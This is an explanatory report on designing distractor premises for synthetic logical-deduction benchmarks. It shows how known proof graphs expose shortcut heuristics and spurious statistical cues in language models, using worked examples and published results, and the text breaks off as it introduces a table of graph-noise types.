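# Designing distractor premises for deduction problems with known proof graphs

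## What is a distractor premise, and what does a known proof graph let one check?

In a deduction problem, a language model gets a few facts and rules and must decide whether a statement follows from them. Researchers like such problems because a short program can write thousands of them, work out the right answers, and record the steps to each answer in a *proof graph*. Most of these problems also contain sentences that the answer doesn't need, called *distractor premises* or distractors. The program can use the proof graph to list the distractors exactly, whereas ordinary prose almost never comes with such a list.

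Distractors lower accuracy, for some models by a lot. In *RECKONING*, Chen, Weiss and colleagues (2023) trained the small model GPT-2 on deduction problems, and its accuracy fell from 99.4% to 70.9% when the context included distractors. In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared problems without distractors to problems with twenty distractor rules. Accuracy fell from 99.65% to 98.78% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 76.74% to 50.35% for Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model.

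A model that scores well on problems with distractors may be doing *premise selection*, which means picking out the premises the answer needs and relying on them. Or it may be using a *shortcut*, a rule of thumb that gives the right answer on that dataset without using the proof. An experimenter can't tell which from the score alone. Whether they can tell at all depends a good deal on how the distractors relate to the proof.

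### Facts, rules and the proof graph

Here is a small problem. Its nouns are invented, so that nothing a model has learned about real animals can help.

> Rex is a wumpus. Every wumpus is a tumpus. Every tumpus is a vumpus. Every vumpus is bright.
>
> Is Rex bright?

"Rex is a wumpus" is a *fact* because it ascribes something to a named individual. The other three sentences before the question are *rules*, each leading from a condition to a conclusion. Facts and rules together are the *premises*, and the whole set of premises is the *theory*. A rule may have several conditions, so its general form is A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ → B, where ∧ means "and". *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) treats a fact as a rule with no conditions, and defines a statement as provable if it is a given fact or the conclusion of a rule whose conditions are all provable. Working backwards,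 "Rex is bright" is provable if "Rex is a vumpus" is, which is provable if "Rex is a tumpus" is, and so on down to the fact that Rex is a wumpus.

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, give the definition of a proof graph that suits this purpose best. The nodes are facts and rules. An arrow runs from a fact to any rule whose condition it helps to satisfy, and from a rule to the fact that it yields. No path of arrows returns to its starting point. For Rex the graph is a single line:

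Rex is a wumpus → *rule 1* → Rex is a tumpus → *rule 2* → Rex is a vumpus → *rule 3* → Rex is bright

Four of the seven nodes are premises (one fact and three rules). The other three are conclusions that are not in the context, and a model has to supply them. A rule such as "if someone is young and round then they are kind" would make the graph branch, because it requires two facts.

### How a generator finds the unused premises

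The standard recipe comes from RuleTaker, a dataset that Clark, Tafjord and Richardson built at the Allen Institute for AI and described in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020). Their program draws a random theory with 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules. It then runs exhaustive forward inference, applying every rule whose conditions hold and adding the conclusions to the facts until nothing new appears, and records the proofs. If the theory contradicts itself, or if no conclusion requires a deep enough proof, the program discards it and draws another. Otherwise, it chooses questions from both the statements it derived and statements it could not derive, then turns everything into English with templates.

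ProofWriter reuses and repairs this data, and stores with each theory all possible proofs of all its consequences. Some questions in the set with the deepest proofs have over 3,000 proofs.

Storing all the proofs matters more than it may seem. Let C be the set of premises in the context, let P₁, …, Pₙ be the proofs of the answer, and let prem(Pᵢ) be the premises that proof Pᵢ uses. Then

- distractors = C minus (prem(P₁) ∪ … ∪ prem(Pₙ)), the premises that no proof uses;
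- critical premises = prem(P₁) ∩ … ∩ prem(Pₙ), the premises that every proof uses.

The term "critical" comes from Clark and colleagues, who count 1 to 6 of the roughly 15 to 20 sentences in a theory as critical to a typical provable statement. When a statement has more than one proof, some premises can be neither critical nor distractors, because one proof uses them and another does not. Deleting such a premise leaves the answer unchanged, just as deleting a distractor does. A designer who stores only one proof and marks everything outside it as a distractor will therefore sometimes mislabel a premise that another proof uses.

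Whether a premise is a distractor also depends on the question. In Chen and colleagues' example from ProofWriter, "Charlie is White" is irrelevant to whether Harry is red, but it would answer a question about Charlie. They count an average of about seven distractors per ProofWriter question. These are randomly drawn premises that the proof doesn't use, and nobody chose how each one should relate to it. One can instead start with a known proof and add distractors on purpose, as Saparov and He (2022) do for their PrOntoQA dataset in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*.

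### Unprovable: false or unknown?

Suppose the question were "Is Rex a grimpus?" Nothing in the theory is relevant to it. On the *closed-world* reading, any statement that does not follow from the theory is false, so the answer is "no". On the *open-world* reading, the answer is "unknown", because "no" would require a proof that Rex is not a grimpus. ProofWriter has a version for each reading.

The open-world version is usually better for work with distractors. A closed-world "no" that rests on a failed search through the entire theory has no proof graph, so there is no short list of needed premises to compare with the unneeded ones. Clark and colleagues, who use the closed-world reading, restrict their test of needed and unneeded sentences to provable statements in theories without negation. ProofWriter's closed-world version also doesn't allow negative facts or negative conclusions, because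 they would be redundant, so a sentence like "every yumpus is not bright" could not appear. Two of the distractors below end in "not bright", so the Rex problem uses the open-world reading.

### Six distractors for one proof

Leaving out the names Rex and Sam, we can draw each rule as an arrow between two *literals*. A literal is a statement or its negation, such as "bright" or "not bright", and these two count as different nodes. The proof is the row wumpus → tumpus → vumpus → bright. A distractor is *connected* if following rules in either direction leads from it to a node in that row, and *disconnected* otherwise. A distractor rule is *reachable* if the given facts prove its condition, so that applying it is a valid but useless step.

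| | Added premises | Connected? | Reachable? | Word shared with the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Every sterpus is a rompus. | no | no | none |
| D2 | Every yumpus is not bright. | no | no | bright |
| D3 | Every tumpus is a dumpus. | yes, at "tumpus" | yes, for Rex | tumpus |
| D4 | Every grimpus is bright. | yes, at "bright" | no | bright |
| D5 | Sam is a zumpus. Every zumpus is a lempus. Every lempus is a jompus. Every jompus is not bright. | no | yes, for Sam | bright |
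| D6 | D3 and, in a context that holds D5, "every lempus is a dumpus". | yes, through "dumpus" | yes, for both | tumpus |

D1 is the mildest case and a common one. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) surrounds a chain of four rules with up to 128 D1 rules, which are meant to share no terms with the chain. Accuracy fell only for some models, and only when many distractors were added.

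D2 contains the word the question asks about, "bright", but negates it. It still counts as disconnected, because it ends at "not bright" and the proof ends at "bright". This is a convention that suits forward inference. A prover for full classical logic could use D2 backwards, inferring "Rex is not a yumpus" from "Rex is bright", but RuleTaker's forward inference never does this.

D3 and D4 both connect to the proof, but at opposite ends. Someone who reasons forwards from Rex reaches a fork at "tumpus", where D3 leads to the true but useless conclusion that Rex is a dumpus. This is a *dead end*, a chain of reachable distractors (here only one rule long) that never reaches the question. Someone who reasons backwards from "bright" meets a fork at the first step, between vumpus and grimpus, and the grimpus branch fails because nothing proves that Rex is a grimpus. One of the two methods in Zheng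 and colleagues' generator produces both kinds of distractor by replacing one term in a proof rule with a new one. Replacing "vumpus" with "dumpus" in rule 2 gives D3, and replacing it with "grimpus" in rule 3 gives D4.

D5 is a *mirror chain* that has the same form and length as the proof but is about another individual and ends in the opposite answer. Every rule in it is reachable, because Sam is a zumpus, but the chain is disconnected. Strictly by the definition, it is also a dead end, because it never reaches Rex. The most similar design in the literature is in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), which adds irrelevant proof trees that differ from the real one only in the names of the people. D5 also changes the nouns and reverses the answer.

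D6 joins Rex's chain and Sam's chain at "dumpus", where both stop. The only new conclusions are that Rex and Sam are dumpuses, because no rule leads on from there. But there is now a path from "tumpus" to "dumpus" and back up to "lempus", so all of D5 has become connected even though its wording is the same. If D2 is in the same context, it has become connected too, through "not bright". Connection therefore depends on the whole context, and a designer has to recheck it after each addition. With everything in place, the Rex problem has thirteen premises, of which the answer needs four.

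### Three checks after any addition

A distractor must leave the answer unchanged. Under the open-world reading with plain forward inference, adding a premise never invalidates an existing proof, so "Rex is bright" stays provable. But a new premise can change an answer that was "unknown". For example, D3 changes the answer to "Is Rex a dumpus?" from "unknown" to "yes", so it is not a distractor for that question.

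Zheng and colleagues define a distractor rule as one that shares terms with the theory and doesn't change the answer to *any* question. D1 doesn't meet this definition because it shares no terms with the theory. Read literally, the definition also excludes D3 and nearly every other rule, since adding a rule normally makes at least that rule itself provable. The definition makes more sense if "any question" means any question in the original theory's vocabulary. On that reading, a distractor that introduces a new word is much less likely to change an answer. For example, no other premise mentions dumpuses, so we can make "every tumpus is a dumpus" true by supposing that everything is a dumpus, without affecting any of the original questions. For D4, we can suppose that nothing is a grimpus.

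*No second proof has appeared.* Distractors that use new words can still create a second proof if two of them share a new word. Adding "every dumpus is a vumpus" alongside D3 creates two routes from tumpus to vumpus. The answer is still yes, so the first check passes, but D3 is now part of a proof and rule 2 is no longer critical. A model that went through "dumpus" would be reasoning validly, but an experimenter using the old labels would count it as distracted. Catching this requires listing all the proofs again, whereas benchmark builders tend to compare only answers. Zheng and colleagues, for instance, have a language model put each problem into English and translate the English back into logic, then keep the problem if Vampire, an automatic theorem prover, returns the intended label. This is a sensible guard against mistranslation (they inspected 50 problems by hand and found no errors),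 but it does not count proofs.

*The theory is still consistent.* Adding "every dumpus is not bright" alongside D3 would make Rex both bright and not bright. In classical logic, inconsistent premises entail every statement, so the distinction between needed and unneeded premises is no longer useful. Forward inference does not derive every statement, but it still proves both answers. Clark and colleagues discard such theories, and *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) prunes chains that contain a contradiction. Islam and colleagues deliberately build inconsistent problems and count "Indeterminate" as the right response, though they acknowledge that this is a scoring convention and that they don't instruct the model in the prompt to use the label this way.

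D1 to D6 pass all three checks, separately or together. D5 passes only because it is about Sam. If it were "Rex is a zumpus" instead, the theory would contradict itself. Negated rules can cause other failures, and so can the checking software. Tafjord and colleagues found that a bug in RuleTaker's own checker had let through a few theories whose statements could have more than one valid set of truth values. One way to address this is to use an independent implementation. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) compares the open-world RuleTaker language against two, one using a SAT solver and the other an SMT solver. Both solvers search for a way to make a set of formulas true together.

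### From the proof graph to the model

With trustworthy labels, one can test whether a model treats needed and unneeded premises differently, most simply by deleting sentences. Clark and colleagues took 5,904 provable statements and removed the sentences of each theory one at a time, which gave about 114,000 altered problems to test a trained RoBERTa model on. When they removed an irrelevant sentence, the model correctly kept its answer over 99% of the time. When they removed a critical one, the answer should have changed from true to false, and the model made that change in 81% of the cases it had originally got right. In the other 19%, it still answered "true" without a premise that every proof requires. Deletion tests use only the model's inputs and outputs, while attention analysis, probes and activation patching use its internal values.

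*Attention* is the step in which a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, moves information from one place in the text to another. The network splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector, or list of numbers, for each token through a stack of layers. In a model that writes from left to right, each layer computes positive weights aᵢⱼ, which sum to one, for token i over itself and the tokens before it. Token i then receives the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is a vector computed from token j. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. In the Rex problem, one could add up the weight that the last token of the question gives to each premise and check whether rules 1 to 3 get more than D1. The weights are easy to obtain but hard to interpret, because a heavily weighted vⱼ may contribute almost nothing, later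 layers may discard what it contributes, and the vector at the end of one sentence may already carry information from earlier sentences.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that an experimenter trains on the model's vectors. The experimenter takes the vector h at the end of each premise, labels it "needed" or "not needed" from the proof graph, and fits weights w and b so that w·h + b is positive for the needed premises. If the probe succeeds on problems it was not trained on, the vectors contain information that correlates with whether a premise is needed. That information might be superficial. With D1 as the only distractor, a probe could do well by detecting whether a premise's words occur elsewhere in the context. Success also doesn't show that the model itself uses the information the probe found. In a left-to-right model, the vector at a premise cannot depend on a question that comes later,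 so either the question has to come before the premises or the probe has to use vectors at positions after the question.

*Activation patching* replaces some of a model's internal vectors and measures how its answer changes. It needs two prompts that differ in one place. The first is the Rex problem with D1 and D5 in the context, and the second is the same except that rule 2 becomes "every tumpus is a lempus". This change connects Rex to Sam's chain, so it now follows that Rex is not bright. We run the model on both prompts, then run it on the second again, this time replacing the vector at the changed word in a chosen layer with the corresponding vector from the first run. Let d be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". The fraction (d_patched − d_second) / (d_first − d_second) is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if it fully restored the first answer. A value near 1 means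 that the answer depends on what the model represents at that word in that layer, which neither attention weights nor a probe can establish. For comparison, we patch the vectors at D1 in the same way, which should leave the answer at "no".

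## How can a model answer correctly without selecting premises?

Saparov and He added distractors to PrOntoQA because its problems were too easy without them. In 2022, they found that OpenAI's InstructGPT labelled distractor-free problems "true" or "false" almost perfectly. The model could do this without reasoning because of how their program wrote the problems.

The program first generates an *ontology*, here a line of 3 to 10 concepts in which each is a subtype of the next, as in "every cat is a carnivore" and "every carnivore is a mammal". Concepts can also have properties, as in "every carnivore is not herbivorous". The program then places an individual somewhere on the line ("Fae is a cat") and moves up the line a chosen number of steps. The statement it reaches is the conclusion of the proof. The question is about either that conclusion or its negation, with equal probability, so "true"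 and "false" are about equally common.

A model can answer correctly without selecting premises because only one sentence in the context mentions the property in the question. Asked whether Fae is herbivorous, the model can search for "herbivorous", find "every carnivore is not herbivorous", and answer "false". It has to compare the *polarity* of that sentence and the question (whether each contains a "not"), but it never has to determine whether Fae is a carnivore.

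To fix this, Saparov and He added one sentence to each problem. The program generates a new concept with no link to the ontology and gives it the opposite of the property in the question. If the ontology contains "every mammal is a vertebrate" and the question is about vertebrates, the program might insert "every insect is not a vertebrate" at a random position in the context. D2 in the Rex problem, "every yumpus is not bright", is one such sentence.

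Saparov and He describe this step in the same words in their October 2022 preprint and the March 2023 conference version, so there is no sign that they changed the distractor. In the preprint, they took the correlation between right answers and valid written proofs to suggest that GPT-3 was reasoning rather than relying on heuristics, but in the conference version they say only that answer accuracy is an appropriate measure of reasoning.

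With the extra sentence added, InstructGPT fell to chance on five-step problems with invented nouns when the rules appeared in reverse proof order. This suggests that at least some of the model's earlier success came from the heuristic, because one unrelated sentence shouldn't matter much to a model that follows the chain. However, this isn't a controlled comparison with the near-perfect result.

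### What shortcuts score on the Rex problem

D2 removes one shortcut. To see which ones remain, consider a family of Rex problems with random nouns and sentence order. In half of them, the answer is "yes". In the other half, we swap "bright" and "not bright" in every premise, so the proof ends in "not bright" and the answer is "no". Call any rule that ends in "bright" or "not bright" a *brightness rule*. A shortcut picks one brightness rule and answers "yes" if it ends in "bright" or "no" if it ends in "not bright". If it can't choose between two rules, it guesses and is right half the time.

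The scores below are a derivation from these definitions, not measurements of any model.

| Shortcut | Which brightness rule it picks | No distractor | D2 | D5 | D5 and D6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity copying | the only one in the context | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Word matching | the one whose condition word occurs in another premise | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Component matching | the one that some path of premises joins to Rex, ignoring direction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
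| Nearest rule | the one with the shortest such path to Rex | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Polarity copying* fails once D2 is in the context, because there is then a rule for each answer. The two answers must have the same number of rules, though. If a designer added two rules that end in "not bright", the right answer would be the rarer polarity, and a model could score 100% by picking it. With D1 to D6 all present, there are two rules of each polarity.

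*Word matching* still works with D2 because "vumpus" occurs in both rule 2 and rule 3, whereas "yumpus" occurs only in the distractor. It also solves any PrOntoQA question that follows the published recipe, since the distractor's noun is always new. In one of Saparov and He's examples, the question is whether Alex is hot. The proof uses "every dumpus is not hot", and the distractor is "every yumpus is hot". Two other sentences mention dumpuses, but no others mention yumpuses. InstructGPT got this problem wrong, so it evidently wasn't using word matching there. Word matching fails with D5 because "jompus", like "vumpus", is also the conclusion of another rule.

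*Component matching* takes a little more work, because the model has to find which premises are connected. With D5, Rex's premises form one cluster and Sam's form another, so the model can answer by using the brightness rule in Rex's cluster. D6 connects the two clusters at "dumpus".

*Nearest rule* still works even on D6. If we count the fact about Rex as one link and each rule as another, "bright" is four links from Rex, while "not bright" is six links away, through wumpus, tumpus, dumpus, lempus and jompus. A designer can make both paths four links long by joining the chains elsewhere, with "every wumpus is a dumpus" and "every jompus is a dumpus". But removing one cue can easily create another. In this version, "jompus" occurs in three premises and "vumpus" in only two, so a model could pick the brightness rule whose condition word is rarer.

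In this family, 50% is also the lowest score a designer can force on the first three shortcuts. The brightness rule in the proof always passes their tests because it is about brightness, its condition word occurs elsewhere, and it is connected to Rex. A distractor that passes the same tests can force a guess, but it can't make the shortcut consistently select the wrong rule. Distance is different because a proof doesn't have to be short. If the proof had four rules and the chains still met at "wumpus" and "jompus", the wrong rule would be nearer and the nearest-rule shortcut would score 0%. That score would be much clearer evidence of a shortcut than 50%, which could also come from a model that tries to reason but makes mistakes.

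Adding more wrong paths helps only if they reach a rule about the property in question. Hao and colleagues later proposed ProsQA to fix PrOntoQA's shortcomings as a test of search, and according to *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026), it generally has more distractor paths. In the Rex problem with D2, though, word matching would still score 100% even with a hundred extra paths that never reach a brightness rule.

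### Why the opposite answer is never reachable for Rex

No consistent problem can contain a stronger distractor, a chain that starts from Rex and leads to the opposite answer. If the context includes "every X is not bright" and this rule is reachable for Rex, applying it proves "Rex is not bright". Since "Rex is bright" is already provable, the problem fails the consistency check, just as it would with D3 and "every dumpus is not bright".

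So whenever the answer is "yes", every rule that ends in "not bright" has a condition that the facts don't prove for Rex. They may prove it for Sam, as in D5, or for nobody, as in D2. If a rule has several conditions, the facts may prove some of them for Rex. "Every tumpus that is also a grimpus is not bright" comes as close as a rule can to applying to Rex, because Rex is a tumpus and only the grimpus condition is unproven.

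In every such problem, the right brightness rule is therefore the one reachable for Rex, which depends on the direction of the rules. Shared words, clusters and distances only correlate with reachability. A good test removes these correlations, so that a model can pick out the right rule only by using the direction of the rules.

For a small example, leave out Sam and the other distractors and add these three rules to Rex's proof:

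> Every wumpus is a lempus. Every jompus is a lempus. Every jompus is not bright.

If you ignore the direction of the rules, there are now two paths from "wumpus", one to "bright" and one to "not bright". They have the same length, and the words along them occur equally often. The only structural difference is that the middle rule of the new path points the wrong way, so Rex being a lempus doesn't make him a jompus. All four shortcuts in the table score 50% here.

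A model could still take a shortcut by checking only whether some rule concludes "vumpus" or "jompus", which is one step of backward reasoning instead of the whole proof. A designer can make this shortcut less useful by using longer chains and varying which rule is reversed. Suppose each path has n rules and the reversed rule is equally likely to be any of the first n − 1. The one-step check finds the reversed rule with probability 1/(n − 1), and otherwise the model has to guess, so its expected accuracy is 1/2 + 1/(2(n − 1)). That is 75% for three rules and 60% for six.

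When only two answers are possible, a model can also be right by elimination. If it establishes that Rex is not a jompus, it can answer "bright" without following Rex's own chain. Adding problems whose answer is "unknown" prevents this, because neither brightness rule is reachable for Rex in those problems. It also limits any shortcut that always picks one of the two rules, which can score at most two thirds if a third of the answers are "unknown".

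### Cues from counting premises

The shortcuts described so far require a model to choose between particular rules. When the question is whether a statement is provable, a model can do well by counting. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed this with SimpleLogic, a set of artificial problems with 5 to 30 adjectives each and proofs of up to six steps. The problems have no negation, and each rule has one to three conditions. The label is true if the facts and rules prove the queried adjective and false otherwise.

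They first showed that BERT, a transformer from 2018, was large enough for the task. They set its weights by hand so that each layer after the first carried out one round of forward inference, and this version solved every problem of up to ten steps. Then they trained the ordinary BERT on random examples sampled in two ways. *Rule-priority* sampling draws facts and rules at random and then computes the label. *Label-priority* sampling first sets which adjectives are true and then draws rules that agree with this.

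Rule-priority and label-priority sampling can each produce any problem in SimpleLogic, so a model that had learned to reason from one should handle the other, but BERT didn't. When trained on rule-priority data, it scored 95.5% on new six-step rule-priority problems but 57.3% on six-step label-priority ones. When trained on label-priority data, it scored 99.9% on two-step label-priority problems but 53.0% on two-step rule-priority ones. Training on both kinds gave high scores on both, but accuracy at six steps was 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues slightly altered the label-priority sampler.

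Their explanation is that BERT relied on *statistical features*, which are simple quantities that correlate with the label, such as the number of rules. Among rule-priority problems with 38 rules, 49.9% of the queried statements were provable, and among those with 80 rules, 92.7% were. Adding a premise never destroys a proof, so with the same facts and vocabulary, more rules make any statement more likely to be provable. More facts also make a statement more likely to be provable, while a higher average number of conditions per rule makes it less likely, because a rule with three conditions is harder to satisfy than a rule with one.

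Zhang and colleagues found these three features in data from both of their samplers and from uniform sampling. The features' exact relation to the label differed across the three methods, which would explain why the models transferred so badly. SimpleLogic is still in use. For example, *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) bases its training data on the SimpleLogic algorithm, so the same question about counts applies to its results.

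#### Why it is expensive to remove them all

The obvious remedy is to discard problems until no single feature helps predict whether a problem is provable. Suppose a fraction p > 1/2 of the problems with a certain feature value are provable. To end up with the same number of these problems, half provable and half not, one has to generate k times as many, where k(1 − p) = 1/2. So k = 1/(2(1 − p)), which grows without bound as p approaches 1.

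Combining features pushes p towards 1. With 15 facts, about 91% of rule-priority problems were provable, and Zhang and colleagues put k at 5.5. When they also restricted the average number of conditions to a narrow range, p rose to 97.5% and k to 20. Also fixing the number of rules at 58 raised p to 99.1% and k to 55.6. These values of k are lower bounds, since each covers a single combination of feature values and other combinations may be worse. Even when balancing the number of rules alone, they covered only problems with up to 80 rules, which required 5.6 million samples.

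They conclude that removing all such features at once is infeasible. This is convincing for problems that a program draws at random and then filters, but it is less of an obstacle for someone who starts with a known proof and adds distractors. In the Rex family, swapping "bright" and "not bright" gives two problems with opposite answers and exactly the same number of facts, rules and conditions. A model therefore can't use those counts to tell the two answers apart, and no samples have to be discarded. However, this method produces a narrow set of problems, and cues that depend on how the premises connect, such as distance, can remain.

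### Balancing by editing problems

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* edits problems from Zhang and colleagues' random generators instead of discarding them. For each problem, a procedure called r2 makes a near-copy with the opposite label. To make a provable label-priority problem unprovable, r2 usually removes one rule that the proof depends on and adds a distractor that ends in the queried statement but doesn't restore the proof. In the Rex problem, this would be like deleting rule 2 and adding D4, "every grimpus is bright", except that r2 uses only words already in the problem.

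In the original rule-priority data, the label had a correlation of 0.277 with the number of rules and 0.486 with the number of rules that conclude the queried statement. Adding the edited copies reduced these correlations to 0.019 and 0.131. The 0.131 is the largest correlation left among the ten features measured. A model can use this cue by looking for the queried word at the end of a rule, which is close to polarity copying.

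A correlation near zero is weaker evidence than it looks because it averages over two halves of the data. Among the edited problems alone, the correlation with the number of rules was −0.247, almost the reverse of the original correlation. A model that learned to tell edited problems from original ones could use the rule count in opposite directions for the two groups. The paper acknowledges this possibility.

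It also identifies a cue introduced by balancing datasets by depth, which researchers usually do so that a model can't use depth to predict the label. The depth of a provable statement is the length of its shortest proof. An unprovable statement has no proof, so its depth has to be measured by how far a search goes before it stops, which depends on whether the search runs forwards from the facts or backwards from the question. Earlier work matched backward depths, which on random problems left most unprovable statements with shallow forward depths. The point at which forward inference ran out was therefore a clue to the answer. Matching forward depths instead removes this clue.

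Removing shortcuts does not always make a model learn to reason. The experiments trained small transformers, with roughly two million parameters, to give answers directly. When training also included written-out proofs, r2 raised average accuracy on label-priority problems by 7.1 percentage points for proofs within the training depth and by 9.2 points for deeper ones. Without the written proofs, r2 lowered accuracy on rule-priority problems, the kind used in training, by 27.5 points. The proposed explanation is that models trained without the proofs could learn only from the spurious cues, which r2 removed.

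### Is the model using the shortcut?

A cue can predict the answer without a model relying on it. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) gives an example from synthetic data for reinforcement learning. A classifier could detect a real statistical signal in the data, but a second experiment found no measurable difference in how much models relied on it. The paper recommends following detection with an intervention when there is enough computing power.

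Zhang and colleagues did something like this when they tested a rule-priority model on the subset in which they had balanced the number of rules. At six steps, accuracy fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. Most of this 7.2-point drop probably reflects use of the rule count, but their claim that nothing else can explain it is a little too strong, because the balanced problems also seem to be harder. A model trained on balanced data scored 97.0% on the original problems and 94.4% on the balanced ones, and the count is less likely to explain that 2.6-point gap. Training on balanced data also raised accuracy on six-step label-priority problems from 57.3% to 68.1%, which supports their account.

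Planting a cue in the training data and then reversing it in the test gives a sharper result. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) did this with HotpotQA, a set of questions about ordinary text, using a model trained to reason partly in internal vectors instead of words. When the training data contained a planted cue to the right answer, accuracy was near 100% on test questions with the same cue, 13% on questions without it, and almost zero when the cue favoured a wrong answer. Models trained without the cue scored slightly above 60% on all three. HotpotQA is not a deduction task, but the same method works with any cue that a designer can make favour a wrong answer, such as distance in the Rex problem.

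For a cue that can't be reversed, such as word matching, the best available test is to compare accuracy across contexts. If a model relies on word matching, its accuracy should be high with D2 and fall to about 50% with D5. D5 adds three more premises than D2, so a fair comparison would pad the D2 problems with three D1 rules. If accuracy stays high with D5, the model isn't relying on word matching alone, though it could still be using component matching.

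Another option is to read the reasoning that the model writes. McGinness and Baumgartner (2024), in *Steamroller Problems*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini-Pro on PrOntoQA problems with distractors and with real nouns in false statements, such as "all mammals are cats". For all three models, correct answers correlated only weakly with correct written reasoning. Some of the mismatch may be harmless, since a model can take a step without writing it down. Some may come from the scoring, which counted a refusal, or a reply that the question couldn't be answered, as "false". A model could therefore be marked correct for saying that it didn't know when the answer was "false".

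## What changes when distractors are connected to the proof?

A model can discard a disconnected distractor without making any deductions. It only has to keep the premises connected to Rex by some path, as in component matching. If the context contains Rex's proof plus D1 and D5, this filter leaves only the proof.

D3, "every tumpus is a dumpus", passes the filter because it contains "tumpus". Applying it to Rex is a valid step, and the sentence alone doesn't show that the step is useless. A model has to follow the rule further to find that out. Doing this over several steps is *search*, which means trying possible steps, detecting which fail, and going back to try others.

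### The odds at each fork

Suppose a model reasons forwards through a proof of d steps. At each step, b rules apply to the statement it has just proved, but only one belongs to the proof. If the model picks a rule at random each time and never goes back, it completes the proof with probability b⁻ᵈ. With D3 as the only distractor, the Rex problem has a single fork, at "tumpus", so the probability is 1/2. If we add dead ends at "wumpus" and "vumpus", b = 2 at all three steps and the probability is 1/8.

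Most reasoners would do better than this. At the last fork, one of the two rules ends in "bright", so a model that looks for the word in the question has to guess only at the first two forks, and its chance rises to 1 in 4. If the dead ends are one rule long, it doesn't have to guess there either, because it can check one step ahead and see that no rule starts from "dumpus". A designer can prevent this by making each dead end as long as the rest of the proof. In the Rex problem, that means three rules leading away from "wumpus", two from "tumpus" and one from "vumpus", or six distractor rules in total.

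A model that writes down its steps can recover from a wrong turn, though, because proving that Rex is a dumpus doesn't undo the proof that he is a tumpus. If it applied every rule it could, it would reach "bright" after at most nine steps, three from the proof and six from the dead ends. The dead ends would slow it down but not make it less accurate, and they would slow it down a lot only if they forked too. If two rules apply to every statement, including the useless ones, a problem with a three-step proof has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 rules, and one with a ten-step proof has 2,046.

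### Working backwards avoids all of these forks

A model that works backward from the question doesn't face any of these choices. Only rule 3 concludes "bright", only rule 2 concludes "vumpus", and only rule 1 concludes "tumpus", so the model gets back to the given fact in three steps no matter how many dead ends lead away from the proof. Dead ends therefore make only forward reasoning harder and don't force a model to search.

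The same problem affects theoretical work on path-finding. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) point out in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that most proofs about whether transformers can learn to find paths concern trees, where at most one path joins any two points. They say this largely removes the need for genuine search.

D4, "every grimpus is bright", adds a wrong branch for a model reasoning backwards, but the branch is only one rule long, so the model can reject it as soon as it finds that no premise concludes "grimpus". As before, the wrong branch should be as long as the part of the proof it competes with. A designer could add "every gorpus is a grimpus" and "every lorpus is a gorpus", leaving out any fact that makes Rex a lorpus. If b rules conclude each statement in a d-step proof, a model that works backwards and picks rules at random also succeeds with probability b⁻ᵈ.

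A second rule for the same conclusion doesn't always add much difficulty. *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the proof needs (A ∧ B) → C and the distractor is (A ∧ C) → B. The distractor gives a backward reasoner a new way to prove B, but it requires C, which the reasoner is already trying to prove. The reasoner can reject the distractor just by keeping track of its current goals.

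The proof needs extra rules leading away from its statements and extra rules leading into them, preferably at every step, with long wrong branches in both directions. Even then, the forks hinder only some search strategies. A model could work from both ends and meet in the middle. For a six-step proof where every statement forks two ways in each direction, it would try at most 28 rules, compared with 126 when working from one end.

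### Dead ends that a model can prune

A model can also eliminate D3 and D4 without following any rule. "Dumpus" occurs only in D3 and "grimpus" only in D4. A rule can't be part of a route from Rex to "bright" if one of its nouns occurs nowhere else, so the model can delete it. If the dead ends are longer, the model can delete rules from the far end backward until only the proof remains. This extends the word-matching shortcut to whole chains and still ignores the direction of the rules.

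The remedy is to join the dead ends to each other. If we add "every grimpus is a dumpus" to D3 and D4, there are two routes from "tumpus" to "bright":

> tumpus → vumpus → bright
>
> tumpus → dumpus ← grimpus → bright

Every noun now occurs at least twice, so there is nothing to prune. No second proof has appeared either, because nothing follows from being a dumpus and nothing proves that Rex is a grimpus. As in the earlier example with "lempus", only the direction of the middle arrow gives the second route away. (The second route is also one rule longer, so a careful designer would still have to balance the lengths.)

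Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models*, used this kind of pruning to answer questions about family relationships and positions. A language model first turns a story into a graph of people or objects and the relations between them. A program finds every path between the two people or objects in the question, following relations in either direction, and passes on only those paths. Ignoring direction is reasonable here because "Ann is Bob's mother" also tells us how Bob is related to Ann, but it wouldn't be for rules, which work in only one direction.

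The method gives some idea of how much the extra relations reduce a model's accuracy. When GPT-4o did the final reasoning, removing the path-finding step lowered accuracy from 61.9% to 50.7% on CLUTRR, a dataset of family stories, and from 48.7% to 38.8% on ten-step problems from StepGame, a dataset about positions. The method seems to help stronger reasoners less. With GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, the full method beat ordinary step-by-step prompting by 9.8 percentage points on CLUTRR and 8.4 on ten-step StepGame. At the medium setting, the gains were 1.3 and 1.7 points. The GPT-5 comparisons also include the effect of extracting a graph, so pruning may account for only part of the gains.

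#### Seven ways to add noise to a graph

Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues also designed seven types of noise, based on mistakes that language models make when they extract graphs. All seven leave the main chain between the two people intact. The table matches each with the most similar change to the Rex problem. The matches and their effects are derived from the definitions in this report, since the original noise applies to family relations.

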